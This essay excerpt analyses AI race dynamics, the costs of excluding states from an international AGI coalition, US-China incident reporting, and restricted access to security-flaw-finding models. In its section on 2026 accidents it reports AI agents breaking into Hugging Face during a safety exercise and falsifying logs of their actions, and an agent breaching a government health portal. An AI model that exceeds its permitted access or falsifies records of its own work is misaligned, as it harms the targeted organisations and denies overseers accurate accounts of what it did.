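| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

These percentages are too high to be forecasts because the model assumes that AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. The ratio is the useful part. A race becomes safer when the leader is further ahead, and more dangerous when losing matters more to the others.

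A coalition that merged ten developers into one, and faced two outsiders, would cut the field from twelve teams to three. With fewer teams, the leader is further ahead on average. If skills are spread at random between 0 and 1, the best of twelve teams is on average 1/13 ahead of the next, and the best of three is 1/4 ahead. With enmity at 1, going from twelve teams to three lowers the average chance of disaster from 92% to 75%.

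Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's skill, and even about their own. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later qualified this, finding that public information can sometimes be safer than private information. Teams that discover they are far apart can relax, while teams that discover they are close race harder. An inspection that shows the coalition is two years ahead may therefore calm a rival, but one that shows a gap of two months may not.

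### Does exclusion make outsiders more dangerous?

The case against an exclusive club follows from the race model. A state with no access to the coalition's models, no share of the profits and no promise about its sovereignty has a great deal to lose if the coalition wins, so its e is high and it has strong reason to build its own system fast. If exclusion doubled e from 0.25 to 0.5 while the coalition's lead stayed at 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%. In the twelve-developer example, if exclusion led each outsider to double its risk to 10%, the total would rise from 14.2% to 23%.

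This is a problem for a coalition that relies on exclusive benefits, because the loss from being excluded persuades states to join but also raises e for those that stay out. No state bears that loss if all of them join, but if one capable state stays out, the exclusive benefits make it more dangerous.

MacAskill tries to avoid this in his plan for Forethought by offering benefits to outsiders in good standing. He also mentions that allies left out of an American project could threaten to set up an "Airbus for AGI", cut corners and race faster. An outsider's recklessness is then partly a way to bargain, and a coalition that rewards it may encourage more of it.

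Forethought also suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially automated AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Outsiders would then have to give up less, and those that could still build most of what they wanted would have less reason to race. The author is uncertain whether developers could technically separate the two kinds of capability.

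Defenders of exclusion argue, among other things, that a large lead gives developers time to be careful. In the race model, exclusion makes the world safer if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. If enmity (e) doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 but the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. MacAskill accepts that the larger training runs in his proposal would bring AGI sooner, but considers this acceptable if its developers can stop and start when they need to.

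However, a project that is four months ahead uses up its lead if it pauses for four months. The race model also stops when somebody wins, so it leaves out accidents the runner-up might cause. In reality, a careless laboratory might build the same kind of system a year later. The lead helps against that danger only if the coalition uses the time to prepare defences or to persuade the latecomer to be careful.

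The second reply is that a lack of chips may stop outsiders from getting that far. Suppose chip restrictions leave each of the two outsiders a one-in-four chance of completing a dangerous system. The total risk is then about 7%, not much more than the 5.8% if both had joined. Even if the restrictions angered them into taking twice the risk, the total would be 9.6%, still below 14.2%. The argument is strong if chip controls work that well and keep working. The controls would do less against a state that stole a finished model.

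Finally, the coalition could publish its safety methods. Suppose one of them halves how much each unit of precaution slows a team down. In the race model, the leader can then take twice as much precaution, so with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, its level of precaution, s, rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But if the method also makes AI models more capable, and so halves the leader's advantage, s stays at 0.2 and publishing the method doesn't make the leader any more cautious.

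Much therefore depends on which methods a coalition can publish without helping its rivals catch up. Blomquist and colleagues list several that seem separable from capability, such as testing protocols, incident response plans, tools that detect harmful content, and shutdown mechanisms. For methods entangled with capability, such as much alignment research, they suggest using trusted intermediaries, or publishing the principles and withholding sensitive details. An outsider in a hurry may still ignore a free method if using it takes an extra month.

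### Accidents and warnings in 2026

AI systems have already caused harm outside the companies that built them, though nothing near a catastrophe. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases from 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also falsified logs of what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

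OpenAI is an American company, and Australia would be a founding member of MacAskill's coalition. So in the clearest cross-border case, a company from one prospective member harmed another. Outsiders can undo a club's advantage only if the club itself is careful. If the ten members in the example also had a 5% risk each, their combined risk would be 40%, and the two outsiders would raise it only to 46%. A coalition in that position should first reduce the risk from its own laboratories.

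States can also reduce these risks together without joining a club. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". The agreement was part of a package that also included a $30 billion deal to lower tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

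In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the US and China also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

A two-party arrangement may last. In Barrett's example, the United States and Canada are cleaning up the Great Lakes. If one stops, the other is better off stopping too, so each believes the other's threat to stop. With ten states, carrying out such a threat hurts the nine that make it. Like the United States and Canada, the United States and China could hold each other to a promise, in their case to report incidents.

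The details are still missing. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Barrett's chapter describes how such rules failed during the SARS outbreak. The Chinese authorities kept the disease secret while it spread abroad, but broke no reporting rule, because the International Health Regulations then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A list of reportable AI incidents could also leave out a serious type of incident.

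Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. A hotline requires little of either side, since it would not slow a training run and each government can use it while trying to beat the other. It does more to limit the damage from an accident than to prevent one.

### Free-riding or recklessness

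Free-riding returns when safety work needs many contributors and anyone can do it, as with testing, monitoring and published research. If one state does less, others can make up the difference, so the problem is persuading enough of them to pay. When a few states can each cause a catastrophe, the problem is recklessness, which others cannot offset by working harder. If a hundred states that build no advanced AI joined the coalition in the example, the risk would stay at 14.2%. They would help only by sharing costs or by closing off places where a careless developer might move.

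Blomquist and colleagues have a related worry about calling AI safety a global public good. The phrase suggests that everyone is responsible, which may let the leading developers and their governments off too lightly. Poorer countries may also see safety rules as a barrier to their development, as many did with limits on emissions. Blomquist and colleagues still think the idea helps explain why governments and companies invest too little in safety, and they offer it as a research programme rather than a policy.

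Free-riding and recklessness call for different agreements. A coalition can address free-riding by sharing the cost or reserving benefits for those who contribute, but to address recklessness it needs a minimum standard and a way to check it. Varian reaches a similar conclusion about the law. A party that is fully compensated whenever the system fails has no reason to take care, which is disastrous when the system needs care from everyone. Courts therefore have to set a standard and penalise whoever falls below it. No court can do this to a state, so a coalition would have to offer the reckless state something it wants or keep the chips away from it.

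Paying for that offer can bring back free-riding. In the example, bringing the two outsiders up to the members' standard lowers the risk by 8.3 percentage points. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten member states $1 trillion, and the outsiders want $200 billion to join. Each member's expected loss would fall by $83 billion, so none would pay the $200 billion alone. Three members could split it and come out ahead, but the other seven would be just as safe without paying. A state with $3 trillion at stake would gain about $250 billion, so it could pay the full amount itself.

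## Which parts of AI safety can be reserved for members?

If no AI system ever caused a catastrophe, everyone would benefit, including people in states that never joined the coalition. But safety work produces things such as research papers, warnings, software and promises of help, and a coalition could keep some of these for its members. Blomquist and colleagues treat safe, controllable AI as a public good but point out that the tools and resources needed to achieve it may be excludable or rival.

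A safety measure can attract members only if the coalition can withhold it from non-members, which it will do only if this does not hurt its own members too much. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Measure | Can the coalition withhold it? | Does one state's use leave less for others? | What withholding it costs members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | For a while | No | Outsiders build more dangerous AI |
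| Evaluation results and incident reports | Yes | No | Outsiders repeat mistakes and stop sharing their own reports |
| Cyber-defence tools | Yes | Somewhat | Attackers reach members through outsiders |
| Fixes to shared software | Barely | No | Members' own unrepaired copies are easier to attack |
| Vaccines and drugs | Yes | Yes, while doses are scarce | Diseases spread back to members |
| Missile and drone defence | Yes | Yes | Usually little |
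| Security guarantees | Mostly | Somewhat | Usually little |

### Methods and warnings

A laboratory can keep a new alignment method secret or patent it, but Blomquist and colleagues expect such work to influence the whole field eventually, partly because safety researchers have usually published openly. Experts who can apply a method are scarcer than the method itself. They work at a few institutions in a few countries, and an expert checking a Canadian laboratory cannot check a Brazilian one at the same time. A coalition could therefore publish its methods and reserve its experts for members.

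A government can likewise publish the results of an evaluation when others cannot test the model. In April 2026 Britain's AISI published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Politico had asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that only Germany's agency confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, and that it had not been able to test the model. The other governments could read that Mythos was a big advance but could not find out what it would do to their own systems.

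Withholding information can also lead outsiders to withhold theirs. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of its bird flu virus with the World Health Organization after an Australian company made a vaccine from one. Indonesia objected that its people would probably not be able to afford such vaccines. Rich countries needed the samples to track the virus, but governments did not agree until 2011 that companies using them would give something back. A coalition that kept its AI incident reports to itself might stop hearing about accidents elsewhere.

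### Restricted access to hacking models

A model that can find security flaws for people who want to fix them can also find them for thieves. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI therefore released their most capable hacking models only to selected defenders. Companies were choosing customers, which is different from states choosing allies, but governments soon became involved.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April with about 50 organisations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan among the partners. Three Japanese banks reportedly received access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators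 of power, water and hospital systems. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer, Americans included, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

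Access returned to Americans first. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide a few days later (Fortune, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get Mythos 5 until September, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed giving it access. Even then, it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI reportedly did not get version 5.1 either, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)).

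OpenAI gives defenders different levels of access. Organisations approved for its Daybreak programme get either a general model with fewer restrictions or, with further approval, a specialised hacking model. In tests, the general model carried out 2% of requests for advanced hacking work and the specialised one 95%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI also limits the most advanced hacking features of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a small group of testers (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

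OpenAI has also put its home country first, though less strictly. In September it promised $1 billion of subsidised access and training, starting with American water utilities, local banks and similar organisations, and planned to extend this to partner countries within weeks (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). By November it had given some access to NATO, ENISA, Ukraine and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* does not say whether any of them uses Astra.

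These decisions show that a supplier can reserve a safety tool for chosen countries, but also that an ally can lose access within a few months. Britain, which would be a founding member of MacAskill's coalition, was an early tester but was left out of the newest version. A government that gave up its own frontier training in return for such access would want a treaty to guarantee that access.

### Fixes that everyone receives

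In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The figures below, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), show the progress of that work as of 22 May.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
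|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the 530 flaws without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. Finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

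One of the fixed flaws was in wolfSSL, software that billions of devices use to keep connections secure. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Only a few organisations could use the model that found it, but anyone can install the repaired version of wolfSSL, including people in China, where Anthropic does not sell its models.

The same happened with other shared software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and Google fixed one in Chrome that OpenAI had found with its specialised model. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik released fixes for its customers.

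A coalition could try to give a security fix only to members. With open-source software this is almost impossible, because the fixed code is public. With other software, a company could refuse to update copies in certain countries. But attackers routinely compare a fixed program with the old version to see what changed. A members-only fix would therefore show them how to break into every copy without it, including those of members who were slow to update.

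The tool is still valuable to whoever holds it, because most organisations also run software that nobody else uses. Cloudflare, which helps run a large part of the internet, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, about 400 of them serious. A state outside the coalition benefits from fixes to public software such as browsers, but it can't use the tool to search its own tax office's systems. Searching private systems is the part of cyber defence that a coalition can most easily reserve for members, but nobody has measured how much it is worth compared with the public fixes.

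### Weak points and head starts

Keeping defensive tools from outsiders creates another weakest-link risk, because attacks on outsiders can spread to members. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious code, now known as NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Ukraine was outside NATO, but Denmark and the United States were members. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

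Keeping software flaws secret can also hurt allies. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows to itself for years, until somebody stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. In May 2017 criminals or spies used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, partly because hospitals had been slow to install a fix that Microsoft released two months earlier.

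A threat to withhold protection from outsiders is hard to believe when carrying it out would also harm members. Suppose a defensive tool is worth 10 to an outside state, and without it, attacks that pass through that state do 0.5 of harm to each of ten members, or 5 in total. Once the state has decided to stay out, refusing it the tool gains the members nothing and harms them by 5.

Supporters of exclusive benefits can reply that members would still get protection sooner, even if everyone eventually got it. Researchers normally wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a fix, and anyone who knows about the flaw can protect themselves in the meantime. In June, Anthropic expected rivals to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so a defender with early access might have most of a year's head start.

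A deliberate delay does not solve the problem, though. If the harm is spread evenly over a year, an outsider made to wait three months loses 2.5 and the members lose 1.25. The members lose less than they would by refusing altogether, but the penalty on the outsider shrinks in the same proportion.

Priority is different when there is a real queue, because someone has to wait anyway. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious software flaws that it had not yet reported, because people had to check and write up each one. If a team of experts can help ten countries a month and thirty want help, putting ten members first protects just as many countries each month as any other order. A state that left the coalition might have to wait up to two months longer, and the threat would be credible because helping it sooner would make a member wait. This order makes members less safe only when an outsider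 at the back of the queue is a more dangerous weak point than a member at the front.

The queue also starts again whenever a more capable model appears, because it finds flaws that the last one missed. ENISA was still behind when it got Mythos 5, because Mythos 5.1 already existed.

A head start is still a modest incentive. If members gain half of a fix's value before outsiders receive it, the effect is the same as 50% leakage. If safety makes up 40% of the project's benefit and head starts are all the coalition can reserve, the earlier formula gives a limit of six members.

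### Vaccines and interceptors

People also have to queue for vaccines, because each dose protects one person, even though any number of factories can use the same design. At the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. Membership of a group with first claim on an AI-designed vaccine could therefore be very valuable for a year or so.

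But an outbreak elsewhere can produce new variants. Southern African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within weeks it was spreading in countries that had vaccinated most of their people. Nobody knows whether vaccinating more of the world would have prevented it. An engineered virus might spread faster, and then every unprotected country would be a danger to members. A coalition would probably want to reserve the first vaccine doses for its members but share the vaccine's design with other countries.

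Missiles that shoot down other missiles can be reserved with less risk. An interceptor can be used only once, and a battery around Berlin does not protect Nairobi. Production is also slow. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. That year the United States told Switzerland, which had ordered five Patriot systems, that it would have to wait because Ukraine's needs came first. Switzerland was a paying customer, so in this case priority depended on Washington's interests rather than payment.

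AI could weaken the incentive by making interception cheaper. Software that guides a small drone into an attacking one can be copied without limit, and the drones themselves cost far less than a Patriot missile. Protection against cheap drones might then leak to outsiders as other AI capabilities do.

### Promises to defend

A security guarantee is a promise to help a state if someone attacks it. It is easier to withhold than most safety measures because it can be limited to named states. The North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, though each member decides what help to give.

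The war in Ukraine showed how much such a promise can matter. NATO members sent Ukraine weapons but no troops to fight, because it was not a member. Finland and Sweden had worked closely with NATO for years without joining. They applied together in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, and are now members. NATO has grown from 12 states to 32, so it is a better example than Intelsat of a large group that keeps something valuable from outsiders, though its members still argue over who pays.

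Outsiders can still benefit from their location. Ireland spends well under 1% of its income on defence, and an attacker would struggle to reach it without passing NATO members. Finland had no such protection when it was outside NATO, because it has a long border with Russia.

The United States makes the same kind of promise with its nuclear weapons, covering its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Such a promise works only if an attacker thinks the United States might keep it. If an attacker would gain 10 by seizing a small ally when nobody responded, and lose 190 if the United States struck back, a chance of retaliation above 5% is enough to deter it. At 5%, the expected gain (0.95 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 190).

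Reassuring an ally takes much more certainty than deterring an attacker. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, said that American retaliation had to be only 5% credible to deter the Russians but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans. The United States can reassure an ally by stationing soldiers on its territory, because an attack would then kill Americans too. It keeps about 28,500 in South Korea. After it withdrew one of its two divisions there in 1971, the South Korean government secretly began a nuclear weapons programme, which it gave up under American pressure. In 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build its own bomb. In several recent polls, more than 70% of South Koreans have supported building one.

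Members of an AGI coalition would similarly give up training frontier models in return for protection. South Korea's history suggests that they might restart their own projects whenever they doubted that they would be protected.

Retaliation against an AI attack would probably be less frightening than nuclear war. If an attacker would gain 10 by escaping retaliation and lose only 10 by suffering it, the chance of retaliation would have to be above 50% to deter it. It is also harder to tell who launched a cyberattack than who launched a missile. A coalition that could identify this attacker only 40% of the time would not deter it, even by retaliating in all of those cases.

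A promise to help a member repair its networks is easier to believe, because keeping it doesn't put the helper's own cities at risk. It mostly requires computing time and experts. NATO already uses up to 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a month from OpenAI for such work. But a large attack on many members at once could exhaust that capacity, so the treaty would have to specify whose networks are repaired first.

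### Promises not to attack

In MacAskill's plan, members and outsiders in good standing both get a promise that AI will not be used against their sovereignty, so the promise rewards restraint but gives a country no extra reason to join.

Nuclear states have made similar promises. In 2010 the United States said it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that complied with it. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. By then Ukraine had no nuclear weapons left to trade for a better promise, and a country that had stopped AI development might be in a similar position.

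A country could trust the promise more if it had some control over the system, such as a founder's kill switch. Suppose a government fears an AI attack that would do it 100 units of damage, and puts the chance at 10% with no promise, 6% with a promise, and 1% with a promise and a working kill switch. The promise reduces its expected damage by 4 units, and the switch reduces it by another 5. Being a founder instead of an outsider in good standing is therefore worth 5 units. States that joined later would have no switch, so the promise would be worth little more to them than to outsiders in good standing.

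If the coalition reserved its promise not to attack for members, states would have a stronger reason to join. But it would also be implying that it might attack non-members. Some states would join out of fear, while those able to build their own AI would have the strongest reason to race.
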